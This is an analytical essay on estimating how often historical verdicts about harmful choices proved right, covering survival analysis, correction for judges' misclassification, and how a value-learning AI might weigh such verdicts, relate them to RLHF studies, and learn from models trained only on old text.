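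Citations of research offer a rough comparison. According to *Pandora's Box*, researchers cite studies that failed to replicate more often than studies that replicated. This suggests wrong claims can attract more attention than right ones, although most people who cite a study believe it and are not retelling it as an error. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) estimated from 228 papers that a published failure to replicate cut later citations by an average of 14 per cent. A decline that size would matter little here. It would lower a k of 1 to 0.86, and verdicts that were right 80 per cent of the time would look right 82 per cent of the time.

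People retelling history can also describe an error that never happened. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, found that most scientists writing about climate change in the 1970s already expected warming, although climate sceptics often say that scientists then agreed an ice age was coming and later changed their minds. Of the papers surveyed from 1965 to 1979, 7 supported cooling and 44 predicted warming, according to Rice (2008), in *Study debunks 'global cooling' concern of '70s*. Magazines had written about a new ice age, and people later remembered those articles. The cooling claim was a forecast rather than a verdict on anyone's behaviour, but a coder should likewise confirm that a supposed wrong verdict was widely shared.

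### Recent verdicts have had less time to fail

Scientists took 19 years to remove saccharin from the American list of carcinogens and 25 to withdraw the classification of coffee. If a verdict has stood for only five years, that is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Statisticians call such a case *censored*, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known.

Suppose a researcher follows ten verdicts up to today, two each from 60, 50, 40, 20 and 5 years ago. Later evidence overturned one of the 40-year-old verdicts after 10 years, one of the 60-year-old verdicts after 15 years and one of the 50-year-old verdicts after 30 years. The other seven still stand, so a simple count gives a failure rate of 30 per cent.

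The Kaplan–Meier method, which Poynard used for liver research, counts each failure only against the verdicts still under observation at that age.

| Age at failure | Verdicts still under observation | Share that get past this age | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 15 years | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 30 years | 4 | 3/4 | 56% |

The two five-year-old verdicts are too recent to show what happens at age 10, so they drop out before the first failure. The two 20-year-old verdicts drop out before the last failure. Multiplying the fractions gives 7/8 × 6/7 × 3/4 = 56 per cent, so the estimated failure rate after 30 years is 44 per cent rather than 30 per cent.

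The method assumes that recent verdicts will hold up as often at each age as older ones did. They may hold up more often because researchers now run more trials, or seem to hold up less often because more people are looking for errors and find them sooner.

Short follow-up can make expert advice look very reliable. The heart panels weakened or reversed 9.2 per cent of their strong recommendations by the next revision, which came between 2006 and 2013, according to the American College of Cardiology. If the average gap was about seven years and the rate stayed constant, 34 per cent would be weakened or reversed after 30 years.

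Survival curves are also sensitive to dates. *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* (Clough, 2002) gives the 50-year survival of liver research as 26 per cent. Poynard and colleagues later corrected the dates of failure, and their new figures were higher.

The date of a failure is the date someone exposed the error, and the claim may have been wrong from the beginning. The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* describes a study of surgical abstracts from 1935 to 1994, which estimated that 0.75 per cent of the statements stopped being true each year and that half would no longer be true after 45 years. If all the statements had been true when published, a loss of 0.75 percentage points a year would take 67 years to reach half. The two figures would be consistent if only about 84 per cent had been true at publication.

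A survival curve misses errors that nobody has looked for, because they have no date of discovery. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* began with 89 prominent studies and found a suitable replication for only 24 of them. If 6 of the 24 had failed, the failure rate would have been 25 per cent of the tested studies but 7 per cent of all 89. A survival curve would count the 65 untested studies as survivors. Most verdicts on ordinary habits are harder to test than a clinical study, so their curves would probably overstate how many hold up.

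### Correcting for the judges' mistakes

All these calculations assume that today's judges can tell which verdicts were right. A judge in 1930 would probably have recorded the campaign against cigarettes as an error, and today's judges may be making similar mistakes. Epidemiologists face the same kind of problem when they use an unreliable test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain the standard correction in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

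Let q be the share of verdicts that the judges call right. Let a be the chance that they recognise a right verdict as right, and b the chance that they recognise a wrong one as wrong. The judges approve a share a of the right verdicts and, by mistake, a share 1 – b of the wrong ones, so

q = ar + (1 – b)(1 – r).

Solving for the true share gives

r = (q + b – 1) / (a + b – 1).

Mazur judged 18 of 31 public warnings valid in the count that Resources for the Future reviewed, so q, the share judged valid, is 0.58. The corrected figure depends on the kind of mistake he might have made.

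| Judge | a | b | Corrected share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Equally likely to make either mistake | 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Inclined to believe warnings | 0.95 | 0.70 | 43% |
| Inclined to dismiss warnings | 0.70 | 0.95 | 82% |

Balanced mistakes nearly cancel out here, but one-sided mistakes can change the result a great deal. Present opinion is likely to be one-sided, since judges grew up with the verdicts that survived. Correcting for their mistakes also widens the margin of error, which is about 17 points either way with 31 cases and grows to 27 in the two one-sided rows. If both the judge's bias and chance are allowed for, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 100 per cent.

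The data rule out some error rates. Unless chance played a part, Mazur cannot have approved more than 58 per cent of the wrong warnings, because he would then have approved more than 18 of the 31 even if every warning had been wrong. If a judge approves right and wrong verdicts equally often, a + b – 1 is zero and the formula gives no answer, because the judge's opinion contains no information.

The same quantities can be used to calculate the chance that a single approval is correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for a positive result, which in this notation is ar/q. For the judge inclined to believe warnings, the chance is 0.95 × 0.43 / 0.58, or about 71 per cent, so about 13 of the 18 warnings he approved would have been valid.

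Low rates need particular care. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV, or 5.3 per cent. The correction reduced this to 2.4 per cent, but the standard error was larger than the estimate because the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 people. Hansen and Tickner's rate of 5 per cent, from four false alarms among 88 warnings, is just as uncertain. Mislabelling 3 per cent of the warnings that were not false alarms would account for two or three of the four.

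Doctors can estimate a and b by checking a test against a better one. No better test exists for most verdicts, so a researcher has to try a range of plausible values, as in the table. Agreement among judges is a poor substitute, because judges can all make the same mistakes. *Pandora's Box* has more encouraging evidence from psychology and economics, where experts were good at predicting which findings would replicate. They made their predictions before seeing the new results, so they were not repeating them.

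### Pooling verdicts or splitting them

A single rate for all verdicts would combine the case against drunk driving with the case against left-handedness. Dividing the verdicts into narrower classes gives a more relevant rate, but leaves fewer cases in each class. The margin of error is about 17 percentage points with 31 cases and about 35 with eight.

The heart guidelines suggest that verdicts can usefully be split by type of evidence. According to NEJM Journal Watch, panels weakened or reversed 3.8 per cent of the recommendations backed by several trials, compared with 9.2 per cent of all strong recommendations. Each class has to be defined by something people could have known when the verdict formed, because if a researcher sorted verdicts by today's evidence, the well-supported ones would nearly all be right by definition.

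The coding sheet gives 18 outcomes, with drink-driving and drinking in pregnancy each counted twice because the amount of alcohol matters. The table sorts the outcomes by the evidence people had when the verdict formed or became widely shared.

| Evidence at the time | Cases | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Large or distinctive harm, found repeatedly in people | Smoking, driving at 0.08 or above, babies on their fronts, no seat belt, heavy drinking in pregnancy | 5 vindicated |
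| A large randomised trial | Hormone treatment | 1 partly right |
| Weak or disputed links in people | Coffee, driving at 0.05 to 0.08, light drinking in pregnancy, spanking, moderate drinking | 1 overturned, 4 unsettled |
| Animal tests or expert opinion | Saccharin, early peanuts | 2 overturned |
| Disapproval, or accounts of patients and prisoners | Homosexuality, left-handedness, masturbation, women's higher education, the 1890s campaign against cigarettes | 4 overturned, 1 partly right |

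Pooling the verdicts hides this pattern, and the resulting rate depends on which verdicts are counted. Of all 18 verdicts, 5 were vindicated, or 28 per cent. Among the 12 that were clearly right or wrong, the share is 42 per cent. Excluding four of those 12, because the behaviours they condemned were never accepted choices, leaves 5 of 8, or 63 per cent.

Splitting the verdicts by who bears the harm is less informative. Where the charge was mainly about harm to other people, including children, three verdicts were vindicated, one was overturned and three are unsettled. Where it was mainly about harm to the choosers, two were vindicated, six were overturned, two were partly right and one is unsettled. The gap between the groups shrinks without the four overturned verdicts in the second group that rested on disapproval. That leaves two vindicated and two overturned there, so one more case could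 change the comparison.

None of these fractions is a base rate, because the cases were chosen to illustrate strong evidence, weak evidence and famous errors. It would be easy to add a false alarm that began with a striking difference between groups, such as the report that left-handers died nine years younger than right-handers. The result in the top row is also clean partly because the coding rules count a verdict as vindicated only when there is good evidence of harm.

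A sample this small would prove little even if it were random. If five randomly chosen verdicts all turned out right, the true share of right verdicts in their class could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If three all turned out wrong, as the verdicts on coffee, saccharin and peanuts did, that share could still be as high as 63 per cent.

### Ranges that the evidence supports

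| Class of verdict | Share right | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A trial in a leading journal finds that an accepted medical practice adds nothing | About 70 to 90% | Of the charges that later reviews did not settle, between half and nine tenths are right |
| A public warning about a product or technology causes controversy | About 40 to 80% | Mazur's cases are typical; the range allows for chance or a one-sided judge, but not both |
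| Everyday choice: large harm found repeatedly in people | No measured rate; probably well above half | Hidden differences between people rarely explain large effects |
| Everyday choice: weak links, animal tests or expert opinion | No measured rate; lower than where the harm is large and repeated | The order found in the heart guidelines also holds for habits |
| Everyday choice: disapproval alone | No measured rate; probably low | The famous errors are not wildly untypical |

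The range for medical practices is based on the 228 charges that later reviews settled in the three general journals, plus 24 from the cancer trials, where reviews confirmed 20 and contradicted 4. Reviews confirmed 229 of these 252 charges, or 91 per cent. Another 231 charges had no review or an inconclusive one. If half of those are wrong, 71 per cent of all 483 charges are right.

The entries for everyday choices are judgments about order rather than estimates. Putting a precise number on them would require a new study.

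### A better sample

A better study would take every verdict from a fixed set of old books, whether or not anyone remembers it. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* searched official advice in this way. It covered 20 medical societies over 30 years and found 129 guidelines with at least two editions on the same topic. In 10 of them, the later edition advised against something the earlier one had recommended, with 11 reversals in all. The societies cited new evidence for 10 of the 11, so few of these changes were just shifts in opinion. A study of verdicts would look for the opposite change, from a warning to acceptance, and would also record the warnings that lasted.

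1. Choose the books before reading them, for example every standard textbook of public health and every official guide to diet, child care and safety published in 1950, 1965, 1980 and 1995.
2. Copy out every statement that a common choice is harmful or mistaken. If there are too many, sample them by a fixed rule. Poynard's team took the first suitable article of each five-year period, then the last, then the second, and so on.
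3. From the same books, list the common choices that the authors mention without objection. Later evidence on these would show how often accepted choices are mistakes.
4. Have one group record the evidence each book gave and who was supposed to suffer the harm, without looking at later research.
5. Remove dates, names and old-fashioned wording, and give the statements in random order to a second group, who fill in the coding sheet.
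6. Record when each verdict failed, and draw a separate survival curve for each class.
7. Publish the results for several values of a and b, with the untested verdicts shown separately.

The study would need about 250 tested verdicts in each class to estimate a share near 80 per cent to within 5 points. If researchers had tested only 27 per cent of the verdicts, as with the 89 prominent clinical studies, the study would have to start with about 900 verdicts in each class.

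Blinding would be imperfect, because any coder would recognise the charge against cigarettes. It would work better for the hundreds of forgotten warnings that lists of famous cases omit. Books by doctors and officials would also leave out much popular disapproval, so the resulting rate would apply only to expert verdicts. Adding newspaper advice columns and school manuals from the same years would capture some of that disapproval.

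## How far a value learner should trust such verdicts

A base rate measures how often verdicts of a certain kind have been right. A value learner still has to combine that rate with other evidence about the case, and then decide whether the result justifies interfering with someone's choice.

### Updating on a verdict

Let M mean that a choice is a mistake, and V that a verdict has formed against it. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

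P(M | V) / P(not M | V) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(V | M) / P(V | not M)].

The first bracket is the odds that the choice was a mistake, before the learner hears of the verdict. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often people condemn mistakes with how often they condemn other choices. In the invented example of 1,000 accepted choices, 100 were mistakes, so the initial odds were 1 to 9. People had condemned 40 of the 100 mistakes and 10 of the other 900 choices, so the likelihood ratio was (40/100) / (10/900) = 36. Multiplying 1/9 by 36 gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, that a condemned choice was a mistake.

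The ratio should be much higher for verdicts that rest on outcome data, because many harmless choices attract disapproval but few are linked to large, repeated differences in deaths or injuries. The next figures are also invented and start from the same odds of 1 to 9.

| The verdict rests on | Forms against this share of mistakes | Forms against this share of other choices | Likelihood ratio | Chance the choice is a mistake |
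|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 96% |
| Disapproval alone | 20% | 10% | 2 | 18% |

If people disapproved of harmless habits as often as harmful ones, the ratio would be 1 and the learner should ignore their disapproval.

If 80 per cent of the verdicts in a class were right, P(M | V) is already 80 per cent for a typical member of the class. A learner that started from 80 per cent and then multiplied the odds by 36 because a verdict exists would count the verdict twice. It should start from the rate for the class and update only on evidence that distinguishes this case from the others.

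The base rate matters less when that further evidence is strong. Public warnings about products and technologies have been right perhaps 40 to 80 per cent of the time. If a new study gives a result that is ten times as likely if the harm is real, the probability of harm rises to between 87 and 98 per cent, and the uncertainty about the base rate hardly matters. If the result is only 1.5 times as likely, the probability is between 50 and 86 per cent, and the learner's answer still depends mostly on the base rate it started with.

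### Why a million opinions are not a million pieces of evidence

Suppose anyone who judges a habit is right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the habit is a mistake. One opinion against it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If 20 people condemn it independently, the ratios multiply to about 3,300, and odds of 1 to 9 that the habit is a mistake become about 370 to 1. If all 20 are repeating what one doctor said, the ratio is still 1.5, regardless of how many people repeat it.

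Most real opinions are partly independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n – 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million people are worth about ten. Asking another million adds almost nothing, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The British baby-care books that recommended front sleeping all relied on untested advice. A learner that treated each book as separate evidence would have grown more confident in the advice with each new book. The case-control and cohort studies of smoking were less likely to share an error, because they used different methods. The learner should therefore count independent investigations and give extra weight to agreement between different methods.

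Errors that people make independently are much less of a problem. Suppose each label in a set of training data is wrong with probability η, by chance and regardless of the case, and that η is below one half. If n people label the same case, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

exp(–n(1 – 2η)² / 2).

If each label has an independent 40 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that most of 500 labels for the same case are wrong is below 1 in 20,000. A learner can also learn from one label per case if it has enough cases. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in 1988 that the number of examples sufficient to find a nearly correct rule grows in proportion to 1/(1 – 2η)², where η is the proportion of labels that are wrong. When 40 per cent are wrong, that is 25 times as many examples as when all are correct.

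These results fail when people share an error about a particular case. If a researcher in 1900 had asked 500 doctors whether masturbation caused insanity, most would have learned the same wrong answer from the same textbooks. Asking 5,000 would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the mistake.

### Training on one kind of verdict

The coding sheet lists five vindicated verdicts and seven overturned ones, excluding those that were unsettled or partly right. Suppose a learner sees only some of these and uses Laplace's rule of succession, (number right + 1) / (number seen + 2), to estimate the chance that the next verdict is right.

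| Verdicts in training | Estimated chance that the next one is right |
|---|---|
| 5 vindicated | 6/7 = 86% |
| 7 overturned | 1/9 = 11% |
| All 12 | 6/14 = 43% |

A learner taught only the overturned verdicts would ignore the 1964 American report on smoking, because officials and doctors were condemning a popular pleasure, as they had in several of the cases it was taught. If it were taught only the vindicated verdicts, it would accept the old medical view that left-handedness is a defect, because experts and the public agreed.

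Neither learner could correct itself by studying its examples more closely. Every verdict within a set turned out the same way, so the examples could not show that the quality of the evidence matters. For instance, the rule "verdicts are always right" fits every example in the first set.

Mixing the two sets helps, but a learner could still fit the cases by subject and ignore the evidence, because both verdicts about sex were overturned and none about road safety were. Its training should therefore include true warnings about sex, such as those about syphilis, and false ones about roads, such as the belief that a seat belt is more likely to trap people in a burning car than to save them. The most useful examples would be pairs that match in subject, date and popularity but differ in the evidence behind them.

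### Believing a verdict and acting on it

Suppose the learner estimates an 80 per cent chance that a verdict is right. If it overrides the person and the verdict is right, the person gains 10. If the verdict is wrong, the person loses something they value and is coerced for no benefit, a loss of 50. The expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the learner shouldn't override the person, even though the verdict is probably right.

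Informing the person has the same possible gain if they act on what they hear, but the loss is only 1 if the verdict is wrong. The expected gain is then 8 and the expected loss 0.2. In general, with a gain of G if the verdict is right and a loss of L if it is wrong, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the verdict is right exceeds L/(G + L).

| Action | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Needed probability | At 80% |
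|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 10 | 50 | 83% | 8 against 10: don't |
| Inform, and the person listens | 10 | 1 | 9% | 8 against 0.2: do |
| Inform, but only one person in five listens | 2 | 1 | 33% | 1.6 against 0.2: do |

These figures assume too small a loss from a false warning. They imply that the learner should relay even a verdict that rests on disapproval alone, since 18 per cent is above the 9 per cent threshold, and that would be a bad rule. Psychiatrists who told gay men that they were ill did them serious harm. If the loss is 5, the threshold rises to 33 per cent and the learner should not relay such a verdict. Warnings can also lead people to do something harmful, as the advice to keep peanuts away from babies did. The loss is smallest when the learner describes the evidence, including its weakness, and leaves the conclusion to the person.

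Whether a learner should override someone depends on the chance that this particular person is mistaken. Suppose the verdict on smoking is 99 per cent certain and fits 90 per cent of smokers. If the learner knows nothing else about a smoker, the chance that he is mistaken is 89 per cent, just over the threshold for overriding him. Suppose he then says that he knows the risks and would choose cigarettes again, which is the best evidence the learner has about him. If 80 per cent of contented smokers would say this, but only 10 per cent of mistaken ones, the chance that he is mistaken falls to about half. That is well below the threshold, so a learner that ignored his statement would override him when it should not.

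The trade-off changes again when other people bear the harm. If a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 would have got home safely, taking his keys costs him a taxi fare. The people who gain most from taking them are other road users, who never agreed to the risk.

A system used by millions of people has a further reason for restraint. If it overrides all of them because of one verdict, it has a 20 per cent chance of harming nearly everyone at once, rather than making scattered errors that average out. It would also remove the evidence that could expose the error. Researchers came to suspect the advice on peanuts partly because Israeli parents were doing the opposite. If a system had enforced the advice everywhere, researchers would have had no such group to compare.

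### Learning from simulated people who make mistakes

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a learner loses by misjudging people's errors. This is hard to measure with real people, because nobody knows their true reward functions, so they simulated people instead. They began with a perfect planner, which works out the value of each situation from its immediate reward and the value of what is likely to follow. Then they altered one part of the calculation at a time to make simulated people who were short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses or prone to random slips. A program observed these people's actions and used Bayes' rule to infer what they wanted.

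Such programs usually model people as *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random mistakes. When the simulated people were systematically biased instead, this assumption could leave the program's estimates further from the truth than its starting probabilities. In one small grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because he can't see a larger one further away. The program infers that he doesn't much want the larger one. A program that made the same assumption about smokers would infer that they care little about their health.

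When the program knew a person's bias, it could learn what they wanted from their mistakes. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the program half the information it needed to tell them apart. Watching one who planned seven steps ahead gave it almost none, because he drove in much the same way whatever he wanted. The program often did well when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree. That is encouraging for the use of verdicts, since "smokers want to quit and can't" identifies a type of error without measuring it. But a false verdict could mislead a learner by making it assume the wrong type.

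### Which question people are answering

A learner's designers can try to get people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and a program infers a reward function from their answers.

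Someone comparing two short stretches of behaviour could judge them by how much reward each collected, which the paper calls *partial return*, or by how far the decisions fell short of the best available, which it calls *regret*. The two standards can lead to different verdicts. A drunk driver who gets home safely has had a good outcome from a bad decision, so people will approve if asked about the outcome but not if asked about the decision.

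The researchers taught volunteers the rules of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then tried three ways of steering the volunteers towards one standard or the other.

- They displayed each path's score on the chosen standard, to groups of about 40. Answers moved clearly towards whichever standard they displayed.
- They trained groups of ten to apply a standard. This worked for both standards in the same game. When the volunteers moved to a new game, it still worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.
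- They changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" produced a shift towards regret too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of these changes also helped the program learn a reward function that led to good play, though training people in partial return made the results worse. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to promote a third standard moved people significantly towards regret instead.

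The groups were small and the game was simple, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had set the rewards themselves, so they could check whether the program recovered them. Nobody can make that check for smoking or spanking. An interviewer who coached people until their answers fitted a model might bring out what they really thought, or might give them all the same error. A survey meant to supply verdicts should at least ask separately whether a choice turned out badly and whether it was a bad choice given what the person knew.

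### Nine centuries of values

Some researchers want AI systems to learn how moral opinion changes, so that they don't perpetuate today's moral errors. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for this in *ProgressGym*. They trained 18 language models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. Each model represents the people of its century. They scored each model's answers to a questionnaire on 19 aspects of morality and world view.

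A learner then moves through the centuries, seeing only the answers given so far. In the first test it has to match the values of the current century, and in the second to come close to those of later ones. The third allows influence in both directions, with the stand-in for humanity also learning from the machine's output. The simplest learner just retrains on each century's answers. Others extend the trend and train on the answers they expect one or two centuries ahead. These are the scores with one standard training method:

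| Learner | Matching (out of 8) | Predicting (out of 45) | Mutual influence (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows current values | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extends the trend one century | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Extends the trend two centuries | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Extending the trend didn't improve prediction here, though it sometimes did with the other training method. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and admit that the models reflect historical values only weakly. One reason may be that the researchers started with Llama 3, a modern model, and trained it further on old text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, points out that a modern model retrained in this way has no real cutoff date, because it was already trained on text about later events.

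The scoring also has the circularity problem, because it measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. If the steps were shorter, a learner in 1940 would have scored well for predicting that experts would soon recommend putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

### Models trained only on old text

Asking a modern model to play a person from the past doesn't solve the problem of hindsight. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write in the style of the period. Further training on old text fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that researchers might have to train models on old text from the start, and several teams have since done that.

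The largest language model trained only on old text described so far is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. A Zurich group has trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, whose training texts end at dates from 1913 to 1946.

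It is only partly known whether these models reproduce old verdicts. The Zurich researchers Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period more reliably, but they give no figures.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) ran the best test in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned 12 old survey questions, on subjects such as contraception, mixed marriages and married women's paid work, into unfinished sentences, and had talkie and OpenAI's gpt-5.5 complete each one with a judgment and a reason. The models gave opposite judgments on ten of the 12. Talkie called spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", although its answers on that subject varied between samples.

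Ten out of 12 overstates the general difference, since the researchers chose contested subjects. They also had to force gpt-5.5 to choose a side, because 94 of its 300 trial answers hadn't taken one. For eight of the questions, they could compare talkie's answer with the oldest available poll, taken between 1936 and 1969. Talkie's answer matched the majority on five, and coin tosses would match at least that many about 36 per cent of the time. The polls came after talkie's cutoff, so a mismatch might reflect a change in public opinion. The surviving print record also contains far more writing by people who published than by those they condemned.

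None of this tests verdicts that depend on evidence of harm, which matter most here. Yakura and colleagues rejected a question about whether cigarettes cause lung cancer because it asks about a fact. Their models therefore differed in their moral judgments, and the experiment doesn't show how evidence of harm would affect a 1930 model's verdict.

That would be worth finding out. Unlike a modern coder, a model with a cutoff of 1946 would not know how the case against cigarettes ended. Researchers could show it the hospital studies of 1950, or the case histories against masturbation, and ask how convincing they were. Two things stand in the way:

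- *Leakage.* Later facts slip in through wrong dates and modern editors' notes. Levine and colleagues found that talkie knows some details of the Second World War. They also used modern models to train it in conversation. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their model's practice answers only from words in the old documents.
- *Ability.* On a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25 per cent, Luo and colleagues report 36 per cent for talkie and 28 per cent for their own model. A small modern model scored 52. A model this weak can repeat the opinions of its time but could hardly judge a case-control study.

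Modern models know much more about the past. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, recent reasoning models score above 90 per cent on its knowledge questions, while talkie is only modestly good even at matching the style of a given decade. For now, researchers have to choose between a capable model that knows what happened later and one that lacks that knowledge but can't follow the argument.

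### The case against using verdicts

One could argue that a value learner should disregard all such verdicts. Societies have used them against people who were harming nobody, and a machine that repeated them would have more authority and be harder to appeal against. It could also make the verdicts harder to correct. Qiu and colleagues worry that AI systems learn current opinions and then reinforce them in the people they talk to. Those people's views go into the next round of training data, where they look like independent agreement. As opinions become more correlated, a million of them provide even less evidence than before.

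Another objection is that the learner doesn't need even a good verdict. If studies show that smoking kills, it can read the studies. The public's opinion follows from that evidence and adds nothing to it, and a verdict without evidence deserves little trust.

This second objection is largely right about harm. A learner that has properly assessed the research on lung cancer should not become more confident in it because most people agree with it. But studies of harm can't show whether a person minds the harm more than they enjoy the habit. The learner also needs some assumption about how choices relate to wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without one, behaviour fits any set of wants.

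A learner that ignores all verdicts about mistakes still has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. The usual default is that people mostly choose what they want, which is also a judgment about people, and one that favours cigarette sellers. Chan and colleagues found that this assumption can be worse than drawing no conclusion at all, but a learner that drew no conclusions would have no way to help.

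The reply shows that the learner needs some normative assumption, but not that popular verdicts should supply it. The learner could instead use the narrower assumption behind the own-standards test, that informed wishes count for more than impulses. A smoker's repeated attempts to quit would then be strong evidence that he is making a mistake, while his neighbours' disapproval would be very little evidence. Public verdicts would still help the learner decide which habits to investigate and what to ask the person about. Even the narrower assumption has critics, and observing more smokers could not prove them wrong.
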